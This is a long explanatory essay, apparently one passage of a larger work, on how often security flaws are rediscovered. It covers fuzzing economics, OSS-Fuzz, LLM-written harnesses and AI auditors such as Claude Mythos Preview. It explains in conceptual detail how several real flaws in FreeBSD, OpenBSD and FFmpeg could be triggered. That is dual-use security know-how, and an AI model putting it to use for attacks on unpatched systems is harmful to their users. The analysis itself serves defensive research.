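A crowd's defensive value depends on rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same flaw. Attackers do not publish the flaws they hold, so researchers have had to measure rediscovery indirectly. They have counted cases where two honest people reported the same flaw, examined a private stock of exploits, and studied the few flaws that attackers are known to have used.

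### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's reply

In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws was worthwhile. Publishing a flaw along with its patch reveals it to every attacker, and many users install patches late or never. If nobody else would have found the flaw, publishing it causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

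Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and C_priv the cost of secret attacks by someone who finds the flaw before it is public. Let p_r be the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw if its finder kept quiet. Reporting the flaw costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs p_r(C_priv + C_pub) on average, because an attacker who finds the flaw uses it secretly until the public learns of it too. Reporting is therefore better only if

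p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks on a flaw would cost $100,000 and secret ones another $25,000, reporting the flaw saves money only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. If the chance is 10%, secret attacks would have to cost more than nine times as much as public ones for reporting to save money. Rescorla thought this unlikely because few attackers know about a secret flaw, and heavy use of it would soon alert somebody.

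To estimate p_r, he looked for signs that flaws were running out. If a program has so many flaws that years of work barely reduce their number, two people are unlikely to find the same one. He took the dates of 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public American database and found no clear decline in discoveries for any of the four operating systems he examined. The most favourable analysis gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years. He later gives the figure as 3.5 years, but his fitted exponential curve implies 2.8. He argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, a later cost is better than an immediate one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to be at least 12% more costly than an honest report to justify reporting now.

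The argument assumes that people find flaws in random order. In a mailing-list discussion that June, one reader objected that he found very much the same bugs as other people. Rescorla replied that it was an open question how often people independently rediscover the same bugs.

A year later, Andy Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* supplied some evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credited more than one person with finding the same vulnerability. Ozment used published reports and e-mails to the finders to check that they had not worked together. Of the 182 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had been found independently by two or three people. The real share was probably higher, because Microsoft could only credit people who reported a flaw before it released the patch,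 and may not have credited all of them.

This is good evidence that rediscovery is not negligible, but it does not show that reporting flaws is worthwhile. With a 7.7% chance of rediscovery, Rescorla's formula still favors reporting only if secret attacks do more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. However, the chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life must be higher than over the months Microsoft took to write a patch. Rescorla also expected automatic patching to make disclosure more attractive, and automatic patching is much more common now than in 2004. His evidence that flaws were not running out has also weakened, because Ozment and Schechter's later study of OpenBSD dated flaws more carefully and found a decline.

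### A private stock of exploits

In 2017, two studies reported very different rates of rediscovery. The first, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group of exploit developers, and Ablon and Bogart examined how long the exploits had stayed secret. They counted an overlap when somebody else discovered the same flaw and made it public.

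In a typical year, outsiders exposed 5.76% of the stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

These lifetimes suggest faster losses than the 5.76% yearly overlap does. If a quarter of exploits are lost within a year and a half, the loss rate for new ones is about 17% a year, three times as high. The yearly figure is a median, which can fail to reflect a few years with heavy losses. Some exploits may also have been lost because the group's own researchers disclosed the flaws, not because anyone rediscovered them. The 5.76% is therefore a poor guide to the risk that a newly found flaw faces.

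### Duplicates in public records

The second study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), used software makers' records of reported flaws. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it, one of which could be the maker itself. It included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where it also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
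|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. The project's records credit only Neel Mehta with Heartbleed, although Codenomicon found it as well.

The table gives corrected figures. In July 2017, Herr and colleagues published an earlier version with more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records turned out to be flaws that the same person or Google's automatic testing system had reported twice. After Herr and colleagues checked the duplicates by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

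The revised paper also withdrew the first version's suggestion that rediscovery of flaws held by the US National Security Agency might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. It explains that nobody outside the government knows enough about the agency's stock of flaws to say how often others find the same ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

Herr and colleagues thought that RAND's yearly figure was too low, but the studies measured different things. RAND measured how often the public finds a flaw that one particular group already holds, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw. Their result suggests that if the first finder had been an attacker who kept quiet, somebody else would still have reported the flaw in about 13% of cases, usually within a few months. This holds only if attackers look for flaws in the same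 way as the people who report them.

The exploit developers probably did not find the same flaws as the people who report them publicly, because they wanted flaws that would be useful in an attack, while a public record includes any severe flaw that somebody reports. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that the two groups used different methods, since fuzzing often finds different flaws from those that people find by hand. The studies also covered different software. About 60% of the flaws in RAND's data were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues studied open-source software.

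The difference in observation time makes the disagreement larger. Public records rarely show a rediscovery after the patch comes out, because nobody has a reason to report a known flaw, while RAND could follow a flaw for years. Herr and colleagues therefore generally had less time to see overlap, yet they found more of it.

The age of the flaws may explain much of this. Suppose a group holds 100 flaws, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. Each year, outsiders have a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. They expose about 12 of the 100 in the first year. If the group adds no new flaws, it has about 78 left after three years, nearly all of them hard, and outsiders expose only 3.5% of those in the fourth year. The rate falls, even though outsiders are as skilled as before, because they have already found most of the easy flaws.

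RAND's data fit this pattern, since the exploits that died often did so within a year. The public records fit it too, since more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The higher rediscovery rate is therefore a better guide to attackers who use new flaws that are fairly easy to find. The lower rate is a better guide to an intelligence agency with a stock of old ones, against which a crowd is a much weaker defence.

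### Outsiders, staff and attackers

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* covers 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium and 6,066 about Firefox, up to September 2022. It counts a duplicate report as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person. In the stable releases, which ordinary people use, people rediscovered 8.6% of the flaws in Chromium and 9.3% of those in Firefox.

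The chance of rediscovery fell quickly after the first report. For a Chromium flaw still unpatched on day t, it was roughly 0.01 × t^(−0.7), or 1% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. The researchers concluded that the pool of flaws that are quick to find is limited, and that others may stay hidden for a long time. Several people examining the same new feature at once could also produce an early burst of rediscoveries.

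In Chromium, Google's staff and tools most often reported out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the proper area of memory, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed. These made up about a third of the internal reports. Outside hunters most often reported use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory after giving it up. In Firefox, both groups reported out-of-bounds errors most often, but they concentrated on different parts of the browser. Mozilla's staff found most flaws in a component that speeds up JavaScript, while outsiders found most in the code that handles the structure of web pages.

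These differences were statistically significant, and they are a good reason not to rely on either group alone. But they do not measure how many individual flaws both groups found, since two groups can report the same types of flaw in the same proportions without finding any of the same flaws.

The comparison with attackers rests on far fewer cases, because the researchers could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. The Firefox component with the most exploited flaws, XPConnect, rarely appeared in outsiders' reports, though with only 18 flaws this finding may rest on two or three cases.

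The researchers suggested that bounty programmes should encourage hunters to concentrate on the kinds of flaw that attackers use. That is sensible, but attackers and hunters may still be able to find the same flaws. Attackers may find many minor flaws in test versions and ignore them because they have little use for them, whereas a hunter may earn a bounty for reporting one. There was also some overlap in the types of flaw. Attackers exploited out-of-bounds errors more than any other type in both browsers, and outsiders reported many of them too.

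### Sparse or dense flaws

The low overlap RAND found has at least two possible explanations. There may be so many flaws that attackers and defenders seldom find the same one, or each flaw may be very hard to find. Ablon and Bogart point out that both can be true.

Dan Geer, the security chief of an investment fund that serves American intelligence agencies, asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Schneier discussed the question in The Atlantic the same year. Each repair makes a noticeable difference if flaws are sparse but hardly matters if they are dense.

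Suppose that defenders remove 50 flaws from a program, and that all its flaws are equally easy to find. If it had 60 flaws, ten remain, and an attacker who used to need a month to find one now needs six months. There is also an 83% chance that the defenders removed any given flaw the attacker already knew about. If the program had 10,000 flaws, the same work delays the attacker's next find by less than four hours, and the chance that it removed the known flaw is 0.5%. Anderson's Brian also removed only a small share of the flaws.

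Geer proposed that the US government offer ten times what anyone else would pay for a vulnerability, and then publish every one it bought. If there were 60 flaws, this could leave attackers with almost nothing, but if there were 10,000, it would cost a lot and achieve very little.

The overlap between searchers' findings can help show whether software has few flaws or many. If two independent teams each find 50 of 60 flaws, they will have about 42 in common. If each finds 50 of 10,000, they will usually have none in common. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of fish that appear in both. For the teams with 42 flaws in common, 50 times 50 divided by 42 gives about 60.

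This estimate can be badly wrong if some flaws are easier to find than others. A program with 60 easy flaws and 9,940 that neither team can recognise would produce the same overlap. Its flaws would be sparse for the two teams but dense for an expert who could find the rest. The teams could remove all 60, stop finding new ones, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the program was nearly secure. The browser records show an early burst of rediscoveries and a long tail, which suggests that real programs contain such a mixture, though probably a less extreme one.

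### When both sides search harder

Making it easier to search for flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which covers military invasions as well as software, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, the attacker often gains at first and the defender gains later.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that the attacker and the defender search independently with equal success. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The last column keeps the same assumptions, except that the defender cannot recognise ten of the 100 flaws.

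| Chance that a side finds a flaw it can recognise | Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws | Usable flaws if the defender cannot recognise ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 28 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 17 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 11 |

At first, more searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker, because the defender has found few of the flaws the attacker finds. After enough searching, the defender has found nearly all of them. A moderate improvement in the tools both sides use can therefore make software less safe, even if a much larger one would make it safer.

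The defender may have to search very thoroughly to benefit. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and if each side has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is left for the attacker. At 99.9%, this falls to about 10%. But if the defender cannot recognise ten of the flaws, more searching of the same kind never reduces the number left much below ten. The promised advantage for defenders therefore depends on whether their searchers can find every kind of flaw that the attacker can, as well as on how much they search.

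### When AI users report the same flaw

The duplicates among XBOW's reports show that other searchers could find many of the same flaws, but they don't show how many flaws remained. So if several people using AI report the same flaw within days, that doesn't necessarily mean the program is running out of flaws.

People who use similar tools can find the same flaws. In 2005, Ozment listed similar tools among the likely causes of rediscovery, along with newly discovered types of flaw and fashionable targets. For example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in image-processing libraries between August and October 2004. Two people who give the same code to the same model share a tool and a target, and may well use similar instructions.

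If a small model can recognise only 60 of a program's 10,000 flaws, its users will report many duplicates and miss the other 9,940. Adding more users would not uncover those flaws, because everyone using the model has the same blind spot, like graduates of a single programming course.

Maintainers could learn more from duplicates if each report named the model and scaffold used. This would be especially useful to projects flooded with AI reports, as the Linux kernel was in May 2026. If different models, fuzzers and human experts all keep reporting flaws the project already knows about, there are probably few new flaws left that anyone can currently find. If the duplicates come mainly from one model, they are better evidence of what that model tends to find than of how many flaws remain.

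Duplicate discoveries that come from a shared tool can still matter for defence. Herr and colleagues counted two parties finding the same flaw with the same fuzzer as genuine rediscovery, because attackers can run widely available tools too. By the same reasoning, a defender who runs a popular open-weight model and repairs the flaws it finds removes many of those that attackers would have found with that model. An attacker with a more capable model may know of other flaws, and we can't estimate how many from the duplicates among users of the weaker model.

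## Automated testing at scale and what more machines buy

People who run the same fuzzer also share its blind spots. Fuzzing is an especially pure example of a crowd, because the searchers are thousands of identical programs that run continuously and use no knowledge of the software they test. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) report that Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and that these machines had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects. They also measured how much adding machines helps.

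### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer that sends purely random data seldom gets far, because most programs reject malformed input immediately. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a valid input, such as a small image file, changes a few bytes at random, runs the program on the changed file and records which parts of the code ran. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it. Otherwise it discards the file. It often repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times a second.

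For example, a program might check the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stop at the first wrong one. A byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all four at random would take about four billion attempts. A fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random, and keeps the file whenever the program gets one byte further, needs only about 4,000. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes this as a way to reach gradually deeper into the code.

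The fuzzer also needs a sign that something has gone wrong, but many memory errors, such as the one in Heartbleed, do not cause a crash. A memory checker such as AddressSanitizer adds a test to each memory access and stops the program with an error report if the access is invalid.

### Heartbleed in six hours

On 7 April 2015, a year after the disclosure of Heartbleed, the security writer Hanno Böck showed in *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015) that a free fuzzer could find the bug. He used american fuzzy lop (afl) with Address Sanitizer on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. The fuzzer could only test files, but heartbeats arrive over a network, so Böck wrote a short program in which two copies of OpenSSL connected to each other and saved their messages as files. Such a program, called a harness, passes the fuzzer's inputs to a particular part of the software.

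Böck used afl to alter the first message of the connection. After about six hours on one machine, an altered message made OpenSSL try to copy 32,768 bytes, running past the end of a block of memory. Address Sanitizer stopped the program and traced the error to the heartbeat function.

Earlier fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because reading too much memory rarely makes a program crash. Valgrind, an older memory checker, could have detected the error, but it slows programs by a factor of about 20, compared with 1.8 for Address Sanitizer. With Valgrind, Böck's search would have taken nearly three days. In early 2014, afl was also hardly known and difficult to combine with Address Sanitizer. Böck had tried an earlier version and failed.

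Böck knew there was a flaw to find, but tried not to use any details of it. A Google engineer soon repeated the result even faster with another fuzzer, and Google's *Finding Heartbleed* now uses the flaw as an exercise for beginners. Codenomicon had also originally discovered the flaw with a fuzzer, one built specially for encrypted connections.

A single machine with the right setup could therefore have found Heartbleed in hours, though the bug went unnoticed for two years. Michal Zalewski, who wrote afl, wondered why nobody had done this earlier and asked on a security mailing list whether the setup had been too counterintuitive (Zalewski, 2015). Arnold (2015) replied in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* that saving messages as files was a clever trick, but that it took effort and would not scale far beyond the opening messages of a few protocols.

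### OSS-Fuzz

Since 2016, Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers on open-source software for free. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

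These totals are large even for software that people had already searched. ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two related image programs, joined the service in the winter of 2017–18 after extensive fuzzing and auditing. Gaynor reports in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that the service began finding security flaws in each within hours and eventually found more than 425 in the two.

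### The cost of the next flaw

Böhme and Falk used two popular fuzzers, afl and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs. They fuzzed 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz for six hours each and repeated this four times. They did the same 20 times with 25 programs that Google uses to compare fuzzers, each containing a known vulnerability. They also fuzzed six other programs for several days.

The researchers simulated fuzzing on many machines, sometimes thousands, by dividing all the times recorded in single runs by the number of machines, so a crash after four hours counted as a crash after half an hour on eight machines. This assumes that machines share every useful input at once, which favors the crowd. In a preliminary trial with 32 real fuzzers, those that did not share their inputs did not scale much better than fuzzers without coverage feedback.

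If m is the number of machines, the number of additional flaws they find in a fixed time is roughly

c × log₂(m)

where c is the number of flaws that each doubling adds. Going from one machine to two adds c flaws, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each further flaw therefore takes exponentially more machines. This relation explained more than 97% of the variation in how many of the 25 known vulnerabilities the fuzzer found.

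Finding the same flaws again takes much less time with more machines. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash falls from almost six hours to under a minute. The shorter time is the longer one divided by 512, so it is more an assumption than a finding, though a reasonable one if the machines share their inputs efficiently.

Additional flaws become so expensive because some are vastly rarer than others. One of the 25 vulnerabilities turned up within 20 seconds in every run, while two never turned up at all. Suppose that a program has five flaws, and that one machine needs on average one day to find flaw A, ten days for B, 100 for C, 1,000 for D and 10,000 for E. These are the chances of finding each flaw in ten days:

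| Machines | A | B | C | D | E | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 4.6 |

Each tenfold increase in machines adds about one flaw, and most of the extra work triggers the common flaws again. Böhme and Falk point out that their relation fails when all flaws are equally likely to be found. If each of the five flaws had needed 100 days, going from one machine to ten would have raised the average number found from 0.5 to 3.2.

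The example also shows how a defender's protection against an attacker with the same fuzzer depends on how many machines each has. If the defender runs 100 machines for ten days and repairs every flaw they find, an attacker who then runs 100 machines for ten days has about a 30% chance of finding one that the defender missed. If the attacker has 1,000 machines instead, the chance rises to 73%. If the defender has 1,000 and the attacker 100, it is less than 4%.

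Böhme and Falk give a more optimistic example, in which Google increases its machines a hundredfold to 2.5 million, finds five new critical bugs and repairs them. They estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines, 5 million, would then have a chance of about 15% or less of finding another. But five bugs from a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, so by their own relation the attacker's chance is better than even.

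### What extra machines cannot supply

Several practitioners told Böhme and Falk that improving a fuzzer is better than running more copies of it. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, noted that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer, since one that follows the grammar of an input format can reach more code with a fraction of the computing. If such a fuzzer cut the time to find flaw E from 10,000 days to ten, it would help find that flaw as much as using 1,000 machines.

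Adding machines does not help a fuzzer find flaws in code that no harness reaches. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of GStreamer, a media framework that OSS-Fuzz had tested for seven years. In December 2024 a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. The same researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that a standard Linux document viewer used but the viewer's OSS-Fuzz setup left out. Some projects had joined OSS-Fuzz but failed to build there, so nobody was fuzzing them. GitHub suggests that enrolment gives the developers of such projects false confidence.

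A fuzzer can run code thousands of times and still miss a flaw that appears only with one unusual value. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without triggering the division by zero that occurs when a certain field is exactly 4,312. Nothing guided the fuzzer to that value, because all the others led through the same code. Other flaws require more data or time than fuzzers normally allow. One in the library libxml2 requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while afl normally limits inputs to one megabyte.

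FFmpeg, a widely used video library, contained a flaw of this sort for 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. Real videos have only a few slices per frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the same number as the empty positions, and FFmpeg writes outside its memory.

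Google had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily while the flaw was there. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes an effort that grew from 500 to 2,000 processor cores and found a great many bugs. More computing was only part of the reason, because the engineers also improved the sample files and the ways of altering them.

Logic errors are harder for a fuzzer to find, because the program does something harmful without failing. A website that shows one customer's bills to another may run without errors, and a fuzzer would record nothing unusual. Someone first has to describe the harmful behaviour and write a check for it. Google adapted OSS-Fuzz to catch Log4Shell in December 2021, the month the flaw became public.

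### Language models that write harnesses

In 2023 Google began using language models to do some of the work that had limited OSS-Fuzz. The models wrote harnesses, corrected those that did not compile, and later examined the crashes. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that the new harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In one project, the number of lines tested rose from 77 to 5,434.

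The new harnesses also exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. In another project, cJSON, a new harness revealed a flaw in a function that already had a harness, because the same lines can behave differently under different settings. These finds are good evidence that OSS-Fuzz had lacked variety in its harnesses more than it had lacked machines. But 26 is a small addition to the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz had already reported, and the OpenSSL flaw was not especially serious, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10 according to The Hacker News (2024).

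Others have since automated more of this work. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes HarnessAgent, which selected up to 300 functions per project and fuzzed each working harness for an hour. It found real memory errors in several projects, but it also produced false crashes because some of the harnesses its models wrote used the libraries incorrectly.

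In 2026 the research team FuzzingBrain audited 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses and proposed 53 repairs. According to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, one repaired harness exposed a low-severity error in OpenSSL that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. The team then generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries connected with Chromium and reported 30 vulnerabilities. It discarded another 52 crashes before they reached the maintainers.

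That filtering matters because a faulty harness can crash a library that has nothing wrong with it, so someone has to find the cause of each crash. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes contacts with the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, whose main concern was trust. They had already received many convincing crash reports that turned out to be the harness's fault.

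### From fuzzers to AI auditors

Two runs of an AI model on the same code can produce different findings, so repeating a run may uncover more flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tested this with ten identical scans of the image library Pillow, using the small model GPT-5 mini. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together they reported 243 different ones, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans. On average, three scans found 75.8% of the total and five found 85.7%.

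A single scan produced about 56% of the total, so each doubling of the number of scans added around 13%, or 32 findings. Up to ten scans, this closely matches the relation for fuzzing machines. The pattern cannot continue much further, because the researchers estimated that this system could produce only about 302 findings. The findings were suspicions, and some may have been false positives.

The Pillow version contained 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed. The scaffold's first stage passed only five of them to the model, so more scans could not find the other 16.

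Repetition reached a limit even sooner in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), where AI agents tried to trigger 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, using the patches as a guide. The agents triggered 56 flaws in the first run and 52 in the second, for a total of 63 different flaws. A third attempt at the remaining 37 added one, and further attempts added none. If every flaw had been equally difficult, two runs would have covered about 79 and three about 90. Triggering a known flaw is a different task from finding an unknown one, but the result shows how quickly identical runs can stop producing new successes.

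The benefit of a second run varies widely between models. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared the validated flaws from two runs of each model. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of all the flaws found appeared in both runs. Two runs together therefore found about 10% to nearly 50% more flaws than the average single run.

The exponential relation may often hold for AI auditors too, but the flaws they rarely find need not be the ones fuzzers rarely find. A fuzzer has to build a frame with 65,536 slices before it can detect the FFmpeg flaw. A model can find the mistake by reading the code and comparing the slice counter with the table that stores its values, which has a smaller range. Such reasoning can raise the detection probability from almost nothing to a useful level, which adding fuzzers cannot do.

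AI auditors can also divide the work. Carlini and colleagues gave each run a different file to focus on, so that hundreds of runs would be less likely to report the same bug. The team looked mainly for memory errors, partly because Address Sanitizer can confirm them. They sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them proved real.

A model can also flag a possible logic error that causes no crash, but such an error is often harder to confirm than a crash. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) contrast the near-zero false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz with the high rate of many AI scanners. They also note that scanning large programs continuously with frontier models costs more than most open-source projects can afford.

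## Claude Mythos and the attempts to match it with small models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some decades old, and that for now only selected companies and open-source developers could use it. Within two days Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. Other companies and researchers then ran their own tests, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the search each tester did before giving the model any code.

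### How Anthropic searched

Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each file of a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. They then started many runs in parallel, beginning with the highest-rated files, and assigned each run a different file to focus on.

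Every run took place in a container, a closed environment without internet access that held the program and its source code. The instructions were essentially one paragraph asking Mythos to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, often several times. It then reported either how to trigger a flaw or that there was none. Address Sanitizer, the memory checker that Böck had used on OpenSSL, separated real memory errors from imaginary ones. A final run of Mythos filtered out reports of flaws that were real but trivial, and professional reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

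About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

These figures are not enough to calculate how likely Mythos is to find the flaw when it reads the right file. If one run in a thousand found it, a run picked at random had a p of 0.001, but most runs focused on other files and had little chance of finding it. Anthropic has not said how many runs examined the right file. Mythos may find the flaw nearly every time it reads that file if only one run did so, but it usually misses the flaw if 50 did.

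At first, outsiders could check few of the thousands of vulnerabilities Mythos had found, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them when Anthropic published. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits if people believe that no other model can find such vulnerabilities.

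Anthropic also compared Mythos with its own earlier models, running each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five classes, and Mythos caused 595. In the most severe class, where the attacker controls what the program does next, Mythos had ten and Opus 4.6 had none. A few more runs of Opus 4.6 might have matched Mythos's count in the mildest classes, but nothing in these results suggests they would have matched it in the most severe class.

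### An easy flaw and a hard one

Most attempts to match Mythos used two of the flaws that Anthropic described, and the difference between them explains many of the results.

One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, in the code that checks who is asking for shared files. The code sets aside 128 bytes of memory, fills 32 of them with a header, and copies the sender's credentials into the other 96 without checking that they fit. The credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, so up to 304 bytes can overwrite the memory that follows, and an attacker can use this to take over the machine. Heartbleed also came from a missing length check, but it made the program read too much memory, while this flaw makes it write too much. The copy and the length it uses are on the same line of code.

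The OpenBSD flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol that numbers the bytes sent over a connection and confirms their arrival. If the other computer reports that it has bytes 1–10 and 15–20, OpenBSD records a gap from 11 to 14. OpenBSD deletes any gaps that a new report fills. If the report starts beyond everything confirmed so far, OpenBSD also adds a gap to the end of its list. A valid report can't delete the only gap and add another, because it would have to start both at or before the beginning of the gap and after the last confirmed byte.

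But the byte numbers start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. Suppose one time counts as earlier than another if the hand can move forward from the first to the second in six hours or less. Seven o'clock is then earlier than one o'clock, because the hand takes six hours to get from seven to one, and later than two o'clock, because the hand takes five hours to get from two to seven.

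OpenBSD compared byte numbers in a similar way and did not check whether a report's starting number was plausible. An attacker could send a number about halfway round the circle, which the code treated as both before the gap and after the last confirmed byte. OpenBSD then deleted its only gap record, tried to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashed.

A reader can find the FreeBSD flaw by noticing one missing check, but finding the OpenBSD flaw requires connecting a missing check with how the numbers wrap around and what happens to an empty list.

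### A thousand adequate detectives

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that "a thousand adequate detectives" who look everywhere would catch more bugs than a single brilliant one, who must choose where to search. This argument applies Linus's law to cheap models instead of volunteers. Fort's company sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities and can run on many models, so the company benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

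Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD a thousand times, so the comparison with one brilliant detective doesn't fit. Fort himself noted that Anthropic's scaffold was very close to the kind AISLE and others had built. A defender with a fixed budget chooses between many runs of a strong model and far more runs of a weak one.

In Fort's first test, AISLE asked eight models to assess the flawed FreeBSD function, so they did not have to search for it. AISLE also told them that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge.

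The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models, even though AISLE's prompt told them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort describes the models' abilities as "jagged" because a model that does well on one security task may do badly on another.

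After a reader raised the question, AISLE also tested whether the models could tell when FreeBSD's code was safe. Six models assessed the flawed function and the patched one three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 on the patched code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

A warning from most of these models was therefore weak evidence that the function had a flaw. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms about ordinary code than about the patched code in this test, which closely resembles the flawed version. But a kernel has many thousands of functions. If a model flagged even 1% of 100,000 safe ones, somebody would have to check 1,000 false positives.

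### Every file in the FreeBSD kernel

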